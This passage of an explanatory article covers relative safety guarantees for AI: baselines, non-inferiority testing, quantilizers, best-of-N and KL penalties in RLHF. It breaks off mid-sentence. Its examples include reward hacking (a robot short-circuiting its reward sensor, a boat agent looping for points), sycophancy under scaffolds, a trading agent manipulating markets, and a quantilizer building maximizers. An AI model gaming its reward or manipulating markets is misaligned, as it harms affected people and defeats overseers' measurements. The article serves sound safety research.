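# Relative safety guarantees: judging AI systems against a baseline policy or a human reference

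## What a relative safety guarantee says

A relative safety guarantee is a claim that an AI system's risk is no higher than the risk of some reference, or higher by no more than a stated multiple or margin. The reference (or baseline) may be an earlier model, a human professional, a simple program that engineers understand well, or the world as it would be without the system. An absolute safety guarantee is a claim that the system's risk is below a fixed level, such as one serious accident in a million uses.

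Engineers in older fields mostly aim for absolute guarantees. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) starts from a precise specification and a list of hazards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and explains that modern AI lacks this starting point because developers train a model on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. The paper treats the relative claim as the fallback when nobody can quantify absolute safety.

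### Why anyone settles for a comparison

Developers cannot list every harm in advance, so an absolute guarantee that covers only listed harms misses failures of a kind no one has anticipated. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a test procedure for such failures. The developer runs the system on a series of independent inputs and records the failures. A new failure counts as unseen if the existing mitigations would not address it, and the procedure aims to control the probability of encountering an unseen kind of failure.

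Rare disasters pose a different problem of sample size. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 100 million, the tester needs about 300 million. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries, which would have taken existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. The same problem applies to language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

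A trusted reference may also avoid harms that nobody wrote down. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution, using the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, even if the picker cannot be sure that any particular apple is good. Similarly, if the reference rarely does harm of any sort, a system that stays close enough to it will rarely do harm either, including harm its designers never considered.

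The sample-size argument is weaker than it looks. With accident counts alone, showing that a new car crashes no more often than human drivers takes roughly as many miles as showing that it crashes rarely. A comparison overcomes the shortage of data only if it uses something other than counts of the harm itself, such as knowledge of how often each system would choose each action.

### Policies, likelihood ratios and KL divergence

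That knowledge is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Suppose a file-management program encounters a folder it does not recognise and can either archive it or delete it. An older program serves as the reference.

| Action | Reference | New policy | Likelihood ratio |
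| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Delete | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the probability that the new policy gives the action divided by the probability that the reference gives it. The KL divergence condenses the column into one number, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio under the new policy:

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ −0.039 + 0.080 = 0.041 nats

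If deletion destroys something valuable, the new policy does that damage five times as often, even though the divergence is only 0.041 nats. A nat is the unit that comes with the natural logarithm, and two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The divergence here is small because it is an average weighted by how often each action occurs, and the two policies nearly agree on the common action.

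A cap on the ratio itself is a much stronger condition. If no action is more than five times as likely under the new policy as under the reference, then each action contributes at most five times as much expected harm, so the total expected harm is also at most five times as high. This bound holds for any harm that depends on the situation and the action taken, including harms no one has named.

### The parts of the claim

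Any such guarantee fits one inequality:

risk(new) ≤ λ · risk(reference) + δ

Here risk is the probability of some harm, or its expected amount, per task or per year. λ is the allowed factor and δ is the allowed margin. Strict parity means λ = 1 and δ = 0, while the cap in the folder example means λ = 5 and δ = 0. The choice between factor and margin matters most for rare harms. If the reference causes harm in 1 task in 10,000, a margin of two percentage points lets the new system cause harm in 201 tasks in 10,000.

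Besides the reference and the two allowances, a complete claim needs to include the harm measured, the conditions covered and the confidence level. People often leave some of these out. One sample claim from Lee and colleagues is that a system misclassifies no more often than the human baseline, at 95% confidence. This includes the harm, the confidence level and both allowances, but not which humans or which cases. Another sample claim is that a system is at least as safe as its previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks, but it has no confidence level.

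The conditions of a comparison are easy to overlook, and changing them can reverse the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and organises its work. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the answers. On a benchmark for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points under map-reduce and Llama 4 gained 18.8. If Opus led by less than 35.6 points under direct prompting, it would therefore trail Llama 4 under map-reduce. Anyone claiming that one model is no more sycophantic than the other has to specify the set-up.

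### "No significant difference" is not "no worse"

When the evidence is a test rather than a proof, the most common error concerns the confidence part of the claim. Suppose an evaluator gives 200 tasks to each of two systems, and the reference causes harm in 4 and the new system in 8. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to +5.3. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, and a careless report would call the new system as safe as the reference. But the interval also includes a five-point rise in the harm rate. Smaller tests give wider intervals, so a developer who hopes to find no significant difference can get that result by testing less. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), written for engineers, notes that a non-significant result is equally consistent with equivalence and with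 a test too weak to detect anything.

Drug regulators often have to judge a new drug against an existing one when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least some margin, which the trial has to refute. This non-inferiority margin is the largest shortfall the testers will accept, and they fix it before they see any data. They then compute the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall. If the end least favorable to the new drug is below the margin, they have shown non-inferiority. In one of the guidance's examples, the observed difference is zero, but the trial still fails to show non-inferiority because the interval extends past the margin.

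With a margin of one percentage point, the test on 200 tasks also fails. Suppose the evaluator instead runs 20,000 tasks per system and finds 400 harms for the reference and 480 for the new system. The interval for the difference in harm rates runs from about 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The whole interval is above zero, so the new system is significantly worse, but it is also below the one-point margin the evaluator agreed to accept, so the new system is still non-inferior. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a separate verdict, "no difference detected", when the interval contains zero but doesn't support a claim of superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.

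Gringras's results include both situations. Before collecting data, Gringras registered an equivalence margin of two points either way. A scaffold called ReAct lowered measured safety by 0.8 points across models and benchmarks, which was statistically significant but within the margin. On a control set of factual questions, switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers moved scores by 1.0 point. That shift was not significant, and Gringras does not claim equivalence for it.

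The value of the result depends on the margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a consultation draft, requires a clinical reason for the size of the margin when the question is how one treatment compares with another. Under the draft, if a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a difference that matters, the applicant should acknowledge that the demonstration is not feasible rather than choose a margin that the trial can meet. The FDA's document covers effectiveness and expressly excludes drug safety, but the European draft includes "non-inferior safety", which means ruling out an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction.

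### From relative to absolute

Even a perfect comparison doesn't establish how large the risk is. Two AI systems with equal accident rates may both be safe or both be dangerous. Likewise, US drug regulations have stated since 1985 that similarity between two drugs can mean that both worked or that neither did.

The missing premise is a bound on the reference. If risk(reference) is at most r, then

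risk(new) ≤ λ · r + δ

and the right-hand side is a fixed number, so the guarantee has become absolute. With r at one in a million, λ = 100 and δ = 0, the new system's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. Without r there is no number to put in. Uncertainty adds up along the way: if the bound on the reference and the comparison each hold with 95% confidence, the conclusion is only sure to hold with 90%.

The European Medicines Agency makes the same inference for drugs. Suppose past trials show that an established drug beats placebo by between 10 and 16 points. If a new trial shows that a new drug falls short of the established one by less than 4 points, then the new drug beats placebo by at least 6, even though the new trial had no placebo group. This inference depends on what the agency calls the constancy assumption, that the established drug still performs as it did in the earlier trials. Similarly,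 r has to hold for the tasks the new AI system will actually do, so a reference's clean record on routine requests provides no bound for unusual ones.

An insensitive test can also mislead. In a trial that aims to show a new drug is better, sloppy measurement tends to hide the benefit the sponsor hopes to show. In a non-inferiority trial, it helps the sponsor by making the two drugs look more alike than they are. Similarly, a benchmark that misses most harmful behaviour would favour a new AI model by making it look closer in safety to the baseline than it is.

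In practice, there is often no bound on the reference. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims in the safety-case literature often rely on a baseline without defining the baseline's own level of assurance. They also observed that evaluators measure many AI systems against human or automated systems that never received formal certification.

### Three kinds of reference

The difficulty of supplying that bound depends on the reference. The reference may be a policy that could have acted in the system's place, such as an earlier model or a program that imitates human demonstrations. Engineers can run such a policy on the same inputs and often read off its probabilities, which makes a cap on the likelihood ratio possible in principle. They still need separate grounds for trusting the policy. Demski and Garrabrant praise the idea but ask where "trusted" distributions come from and how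 to estimate their error.

Human-parity standards require a system to be at least as safe as a specified kind of person doing the same task. Nobody can directly measure the probability that a radiologist gives to each possible diagnosis, so the comparison has to use observed results. It also depends on the choice of person, because a tired novice's standard is easier to meet than a specialist's.

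The world without the system is a state of affairs, not a policy that can be sampled from. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this baseline to define the marginal risk of models whose weights anyone can download. Marginal risk is how much these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. With this baseline, λ is 1 in the inequality and the dispute is only about the size of δ.

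A system can match one of these references and fall far short of another, usually because of the volume of tasks it handles. Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 tasks. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives this as a misclassification rate that may well satisfy a tester. A person who does 1,000 tasks a day at this rate causes 0.1 expected harms a day, or one every ten days. A system with the same rate that does 10 million tasks a day causes 1,000 expected harms a day.

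Whether that is worse than before depends on who would otherwise have done the tasks. Ten thousand people doing the same 10 million tasks would also cause 1,000 harms a day, so if the system only took over their work, the expected total is unchanged. If people used to do only a million of those tasks, and the rest are done because the system is cheap, it adds 900 harms a day. The system is then still as safe per task as a human, but it does not meet a guarantee of no added risk relative to the world without it.

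When a harm is so grave that one instance is too many, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one. If failures are independent, that chance is about 10% for the person's working day and almost exactly 100% for the system's. Real failures would probably cluster, though, because copies of one model share their flaws. The system's failure rate would have to fall to 1 in 100 million tasks to match the person's daily total, and demonstrating that rate directly would take 300 million failure-free trials.

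## Proofs for policies that sample from a reference: quantilizers and best-of-N

A cap on the likelihood ratio limits every kind of harm at once, so one way to get a relative safety guarantee is to build a policy that cannot exceed the cap. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a policy in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system tasked with winning money on the stock market. If the system maximizes expected winnings, its objective doesn't include whether it causes a market crash.

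Taylor's agent, the quantilizer, starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 1, the quantilizer is the same as the reference. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that only considers actions the reference sometimes takes.

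Suppose a trading program has four options, and q is 0.1.

| Action | Estimated gain | Reference | Quantilizer | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the money in the bank | $1,000 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | $5,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Buy an undervalued share | $9,000 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Manipulate the market | $50,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |

The two highest-ranked actions make up only 5% of the reference's choices, so the quantilizer fills the rest of its top 10% with index-fund purchases. The average estimated gain rises from $3,041 to $7,410. Market manipulation rises from one decision in 1,000 to one in 100, while a maximizer would choose it every time.

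### The 1/q bound

The quantilizer divides the reference's probability by q for each action above the cut-off. Actions at the cut-off get at most that much, and actions below it get nothing. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the reference and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the expected cost of action a that nobody wrote into the objective, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

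expected hidden cost of quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected hidden cost of reference

This is the general inequality for relative guarantees with λ = 1/q and δ = 0. To apply it to a single event, let c(a) be the probability that action a causes the event. If the event has probability 1 in 1,000,000 under the reference and q = 0.01, its probability under the quantilizer is at most 1 in 10,000.

The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the bound holds even if the estimates of value are badly wrong or rank the most harmful actions first. In the trading program, which is an example of the second problem, manipulation becomes exactly ten times as likely, the most that q = 0.1 allows.

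### Choosing q

Suppose manipulation also does $100,000 of damage to other investors, which the estimated gain leaves out, and the other three actions do no hidden damage.

| Policy | Chance of manipulation | Estimated gain | Hidden damage | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference (q = 1) | 0.1% | $3,041 | $100 | $2,941 |
| q = 0.1 | 1% | $7,410 | $1,000 | $6,410 |
| q = 0.05 | 2% | $9,820 | $2,000 | $7,820 |
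| q = 0.01 | 10% | $13,100 | $10,000 | $3,100 |
| Maximizer | 100% | $50,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

The best setting here is q = 0.05. At 0.1, half of the quantilizer's decisions still go to mediocre investments, and at 0.01 the damage cancels most of the gain. But an operator who sees only the estimated gain would keep lowering q, because the estimate rises with each lower setting in the table. Demski and Garrabrant make this objection when they compare the risk setting to a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned but also raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

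No value of q works if the only actions with high estimates are harmful. Lowering q then raises the estimate only by increasing harm, so the designer needs a better estimate.

A designer could instead have the program choose at random among all actions whose estimate is close to the maximum. This lets in fewer mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only bad ones. In the trading example, manipulation is the only action within 20% of the maximum. The designer can reduce this risk by capping the goal at a level that a safe action can reach. If any gain above $9,000 counts as $9,000, buying the undervalued share scores as well as manipulating the market. A program that picks between the two in the reference's proportions then manipulates the market 2% of the time instead of every time.

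### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among policies with the same limit on cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a version of the proof. If the designer knows only that the reference's expected hidden cost is at most k, all of that cost could fall on the one action whose probability a rival policy raises by the largest factor. The reference's expected cost could still be k, and the rival's would then be k times that factor. A policy's worst-case expected hidden cost is therefore k times its largest likelihood ratio to the reference.

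Once the designer has capped the ratio at 1/q, only the estimated value is left to improve. The policy that maximizes it, called a quantilizer, gives the highest-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

This optimality holds only when the designer doesn't know which actions are dangerous. A designer who knows that manipulation is the dangerous action can forbid it, which is better than any quantilizer.

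An ordinary maximizer with a penalty for unusual actions may look like an equally good solution. Suppose the trading program maximizes

estimated gain − w · ln(1/reference probability)

When w is $7,000, the penalty for manipulation is about $48,400, and manipulation still scores about $1,600. Buying the index fund scores about −$1,400, and the other two options score lower. The program therefore always manipulates the market, 1,000 times as often as the reference does. When w is $8,000, the index fund scores highest, so the program always buys it. The penalty affects which action scores highest, but the program takes that action with probability 1.

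This gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. If a robot can set its joints to any of a million equally likely positions, always choosing one of them gives a likelihood ratio of one million. Carey points out that on a continuous range each action has a reference probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit. According to Carey, the published algorithms that combined imitation with optimization all used a weighted sum of the two, and none were designed to handle errors in the reward. A penalty on the KL divergence of the whole policy works differently because the resulting policy stays random.

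### Best-of-N

Running an exact quantilizer requires knowing where the top fraction q begins, whereas best-of-N only requires drawing N samples from the reference and keeping the one with the highest score. The kept sample is one of the N, so its hidden cost is at most the total for all N, and the expected total is N times the reference's expected cost. The bound for best-of-100 therefore has the same factor of 100 as the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

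If a harmful action has a reference probability of one in a million, the chance that it appears at all among 100 independent samples is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100 ≈ 0.000099995

which is just below 1 in 10,000. The system can pick the action only if it appears, so this is also a limit on how often it picks it.

Best-of-100 is a little less selective than the quantilizer. With a fine-grained ranking, the best of 100 samples falls outside the reference's top 1% about 37% of the time, while the quantilizer's output never does. The likelihood ratio for best-of-100 approaches 100 only at the very top of the ranking and falls to about 37 at the edge of the top 1%. Best-of-100 therefore gets less estimated value under the same cap, as the optimality result implies.

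Like the quantilizer's bound, this one holds for any scoring rule, but it requires discarded samples to be harmless. That condition is met when a language model writes 100 drafts and deletes 99 of them, but not when a program places 100 orders to find out which does best, because every order placed can do damage.

### Hidden gains and limits on losses

The proof of the 1/q bound multiplies an inequality by the hidden cost, which is valid only if the cost is never negative. Carey examined what happens when actions can also have hidden benefits. An action's true performance is then its explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, plus an implicit reward, which the designer left out. The demonstrations must have an average implicit reward of at least −k. Which policy has the best guarantee depends on what implicit rewards are possible.

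If hidden effects can only be losses, or gains up to some limit c, quantilizing is best. Its performance is at least

E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

where E[U] is the quantilizer's average explicit reward. With c = 0, the formula is the 1/q bound again. With c above zero, the last term can be large. For q = 0.1, k = 0 and c = 1, the quantilizer can lose 9 units on average even though the reference breaks even. The reference might gain 1 unit on 90% of its choices and lose 9 units on the other 10%, and the quantilizer might pick only from that 10%.

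Experienced staff often provide hidden benefits of this kind. Someone who archives folders may make a backup first, even though it isn't part of any objective. If actions are ranked by speed, making a backup comes near the bottom, so a quantilizer may never do it.

If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, either optimizing or imitating has a guarantee at least as good as quantilizing. The actions that a quantilizer drops might have hidden gains so large that the reference looks fine on average, even if every other action does the maximum damage. Since the quantilizer can suffer the maximum loss anyway, the designer might as well take the action with the highest explicit reward. If no trade in the trading example could do more than $20,000 of hidden damage, the maximizer would be sure of at least $30,000. Imitating the reference guarantees its average explicit reward minus k,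 which is $2,941 in this case.

If gains and losses are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee. Any other policy takes at least one action more often than the reference does and at least one less often. A huge loss on the first action and a huge gain on the second can cancel out in the reference's expected value but leave the other policy with an enormous expected loss. This can happen even if the probabilities differ only slightly, because the hidden gains and losses can be arbitrarily large.

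Carey's last two cases matter for claims about overall value. The number of accidents, leaked records or deaths cannot go below zero, so a claim about its expected value can use the 1/q bound directly. In the backup example, the quantilizer is expected to lose at most 1/q times as many files as the reference. But to claim that the quantilizer is as useful overall as the person it imitates, the designer also has to limit the unrecorded good that person does.

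### Plans of many steps

Suppose the system makes ten decisions in a row instead of one, and quantilizes each with q = 0.1. Each step can make a sequence of actions ten times as likely, so ten steps can make it 10^10 times as likely. A ten-step plan with a reference probability of 10^−12 may then have a probability of 1 in 100. The plan gets this full increase only if every step is in the top tenth of the ranking at its point in the sequence. That is quite possible if the ranking favours actions that advance one ambitious goal and every step of the plan advances it.

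For a language model, the cap therefore depends heavily on what counts as one action. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the system uses best-of-2 for each token of a 500-token answer, the cap for the whole answer is 2^500, or about 10^150, which is too large to give any protection. If it writes two whole answers and keeps the better one, the cap is 2.

Quantilizing whole plans avoids the compounding but leaves much less room for improvement. To keep the total factor at 10 over ten steps, a system that quantilizes every step could allow a factor of only about 1.26 per step, so it would keep the top 79% of the reference's choices each time. Over 1,000 steps, it would have to keep the top 99.8%. A factor of 10 is equivalent to about 3.3 bits, or yes-or-no choices, for the entire plan, which may not be enough to make the system much more capable than its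 reference.

The factor does not always compound over a series of decisions. If the harm at each step depends only on that step's action, and no action affects later situations, the total expected harm over ten steps is at most ten times the reference's total. The factor can compound when early actions make later harm possible, such as when a program gains access to an account and then empties it. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

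A more refined method limits the time a system spends in each situation. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with certain probabilities. Suppose the hidden cost is a penalty attached to states, and the reference's average penalty is at most η. The worst case follows from the same argument as for single actions: the entire penalty may sit on the state that the new policy overuses the most. The designer therefore looks for the policy that maximizes

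average reward − η · max over states (share of time under new policy / share of time under reference)

The shares usually give less weight to later steps. If that weight shrinks at a constant rate, some policy that depends only on the current state is at least as good as any other, though it may have to choose its actions randomly. A computer can find a solution in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

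If the ten-step plan leads to a state where the reference spends 10^−12 of its time, a maximum ratio of 10 means the new policy can spend at most 10^−11 of its time there, however many steps lead to it. But the designer has to know how actions change the state and how often the reference visits each state. The penalty also has to be assigned to individual states. If harm comes from a combination of steps, each state has to include a record of those steps, which can make the number of states enormous.

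### A reward signal that is sometimes wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses quantilizing to derive an absolute guarantee for agents whose reward readings are wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so a robot that maximizes the reading will stay in the shower.

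Their quantilizing agent visits every state, notes the readings, picks at random among the states that read above a threshold, and stays in the one it picked. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and at most 0.1% of states have a wrong reading. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful: for any level x, at most a fraction x of the states have a true reward below x. The calculation then goes as follows:

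- With the threshold at 0.968, about 3.2% of all states or more pass.
- At most 0.1% of all states have wrong readings, so they make up at most about 3.2% of the states that pass.
- The agent therefore has at least a 96.8% chance of a true reward of at least 0.968, which makes an average of at least 0.94.

The best possible average is 1, so the agent falls short by at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can fall short by almost 1, and so can one that tries to infer and maximize the true reward.

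The guarantee is absolute because it includes a bound on the reference. Here the reference is a uniformly random choice among all states, and its risk of choosing a wrong reading is at most 0.1%. Keeping 3.2% of the states multiplies that risk by about 32. In a real system, someone would have to justify the 0.1% bound.

The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues say that agents typically can't stay put outside toy problems. The assumption that the agent can reach any state is just as important for safety, because the agent has to try every state at least once. A single visit to a terrible state doesn't change a long-run average, but in the real world it could be the disaster the guarantee was meant to prevent.

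If the agent cannot stay put, it has to choose among policies, and a random choice among the high-scoring ones can fail. There may be many routes in and out of the shower, so most high-scoring policies may exploit the same faulty sensor in different ways. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that spreads its choices over policies that get their rewards from different states. They describe it as unsuitable for practical use, and its bound can be much weaker.

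Quantilization works best when many legitimate strategies score almost as well as the one exploiting a flaw in the reward. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent repeatedly circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets without finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilizer could accept a score about 20% lower and choose among many winning strategies.

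They also ran simulations on grids of 25 tiles. On each grid, one tile had a reading of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four good tiles, Q-learning, a standard learning method, earned an average true reward of about 0.01 over a million steps, while the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With one good tile, the quantilizing agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. Most tiles on every grid had a true reward of only 0.1, so good states were not as plentiful as the theorem requires. The simulations therefore suggest that quantilizing can help even where the proof doesn't apply.

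### What the reference has to supply

In the earlier example, the bound of 1 in 10,000 depends on the reference's rate being one in a million. Showing this by counting takes about 3 million trials of the reference without the event, 100 times as many as it takes to show directly that the quantilizer's rate is below 1 in 10,000. The bound therefore saves effort only if we already have good evidence about the reference, such as a long record of human work, or if many systems can share the same reference. But a direct test covers only one scoring rule and must be repeated for each new one, while the bound covers every scoring rule with the same q.

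The record has to belong to the distribution the system actually samples from. A quantilizer that learns from human demonstrations is trained on only a sample of what people do, and it only approximates the top fraction of that sample. Carey says both errors may compromise the guarantee. One of Carey's data sets contains 380 recorded games of video pinball, so the top 1% is about four games, and the full set is too small to show whether people do something once in a million.

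Demski and Garrabrant also object that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The 1/q bound limits how often it builds a maximizer, but not what the maximizer does afterwards. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the reference. This works only if the reference almost never builds maximizers. If the reference is a team of engineers who train optimizing systems every day, the quantilizer may do the same.

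## What a limit on KL divergence proves

The usual way of holding a language model near a reference is a penalty on the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the language model to earn a high reward. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. The developers therefore train the language model to maximize

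average reward − β · KL(new policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The coefficient β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward.

### The solution and its cap

This problem has an exact solution. For each action a,

new(a) = reference(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward and Z is the reference's average of exp(r/β), which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this policy T. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(T(a)/reference(a)) + β ln Z, and putting that in place of the reward turns the objective into

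β ln Z − β · KL(new policy ‖ T)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the new policy is T and negative otherwise, so T is the best policy.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Optimizing for these values with a KL penalty of weight β = 1 raises the neutral reply only to 23%, because the penalty keeps the model close to the reference's faults as well as its strengths. If the developer uses rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the neutral reply rises to 69%. Only differences in reward divided by β matter, so scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering β, and a value of β means little without the range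 of the rewards.

Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and Z is an average of these values, so it is at least 1. Therefore, no likelihood ratio can exceed exp(1/β). This is the same kind of relative guarantee as the quantilizer's 1/q bound, with λ = exp(1/β).

| β | Cap on the likelihood ratio | Limit for a one-in-a-million event |
| --- | --- | --- |
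| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% |
| 0.217 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | none |

Halving β squares the cap, so a modest change in the setting can remove the protection entirely.

A policy comes close to the cap only if high rewards are rare under the reference. If half of the reference's answers get the full reward of 1, Z is at least half of exp(1/β), so no answer becomes more than twice as likely, whatever β is. As β falls towards zero, the policy approaches the reference restricted to its top-scoring answers, which is a quantilizer with q equal to their total probability under the reference.

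When high rewards are rare, the KL penalty yields a smaller estimated gain than a quantilizer for the same protection. In the trading example, a β of $20,000 gives market manipulation a probability of about 1%, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the estimated gain is about $3,770, compared with the quantilizer's $7,410. The penalty's exponential weighting gives by far the largest boost to the option with the highest estimate, while the quantilizer boosts the two best options equally.

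The cap also depends on training reaching the exact solution with a fixed β and a bounded reward. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). In that case, exp(1/β) is not fixed in advance, and any guarantee has to come from the divergence itself.

### What a KL budget alone allows

Let p be an event's probability under the reference and a its probability under the new policy. If we merge all outcomes into two, "the event happens" and "it doesn't", the divergence can only fall. Therefore

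a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

The terms that involve only a add up to no less than −ln 2, and the term with 1 − p is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives a simpler bound:

a ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

This limit is weak because it depends on the event's rarity only logarithmically. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it keeps 100 times as likely, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline, its probability under the quantilizer is at most 0.01%. For any other policy with the same divergence, the bound is (4.6 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 38%.

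A policy can reach 38% by making the event about 381,000 times as likely and scaling everything else down to 62% of its former probability. A developer could train this policy by accident. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to the rare event and 0 to everything else, and the developer tunes β until the divergence is 4.6 nats. β is then about 0.075, and the event happens in 38% of tasks.

Solving the first inequality exactly gives the worst case for other budgets.

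| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million event |
| --- | --- |
| 0.00036 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 4.6 | 38% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 or more | 100% |

A KL budget alone would have to be almost 13,000 times smaller than the quantilizer's own divergence to match the quantilizer's guarantee. A policy that close to its reference can hardly improve on it. The KL guarantee doesn't get much stronger for rarer events. With a budget of 4.6 nats, an event with a probability of one in a trillion under the reference can still have a probability of 18% under the new policy.

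A cap of λ on the likelihood ratio implies a divergence of at most ln λ, but the reverse does not hold. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exact solution has a divergence of at most 10 nats and keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million event at or below 2.2%. If we knew only that the divergence was 10 nats, the event's probability could be as high as 76%. Ranking policies by their divergence can also be misleading. Best-of-100 has a divergence of about 3.6 nats, roughly one nat less than the quantilizer, but both have a worst-case factor of 100.

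For a language model, the divergence that matters is the total over the whole output. An average of 0.01 nats per token sounds tiny, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, and the model can concentrate most of that in a few decisive tokens. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, advise developers to consider total divergence for this reason. The total also has to include earlier rounds of training, because the limit starts over each time a developer makes the trained model the new reference.

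### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The average reward or harm depends on how extreme rare outcomes are, as well as how likely they are. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true utility and an error, and show that how useful a KL limit is depends on how quickly large values become rare.

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Financial returns are a standard example. A normally distributed quantity is light-tailed. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target M and any limit ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence below ε. If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain over the reference shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

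The proof for heavy tails picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The cost in divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(t))

where P(t) is the reference's probability of exceeding t. With an exponential tail, ln(1/P(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the cost stays roughly constant. With a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t. As t rises, the cost falls to zero and the gain does not.

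A similar construction shows the size of the effect. If a policy shifts a probability of 1/ln²(1/p) onto an outcome that has probability p under the reference, the divergence is at most 1/ln(1/p). Suppose the reward model's error on such an outcome is p^(−1/2) in the heavy-tailed case and ln(1/p) in the light-tailed case.

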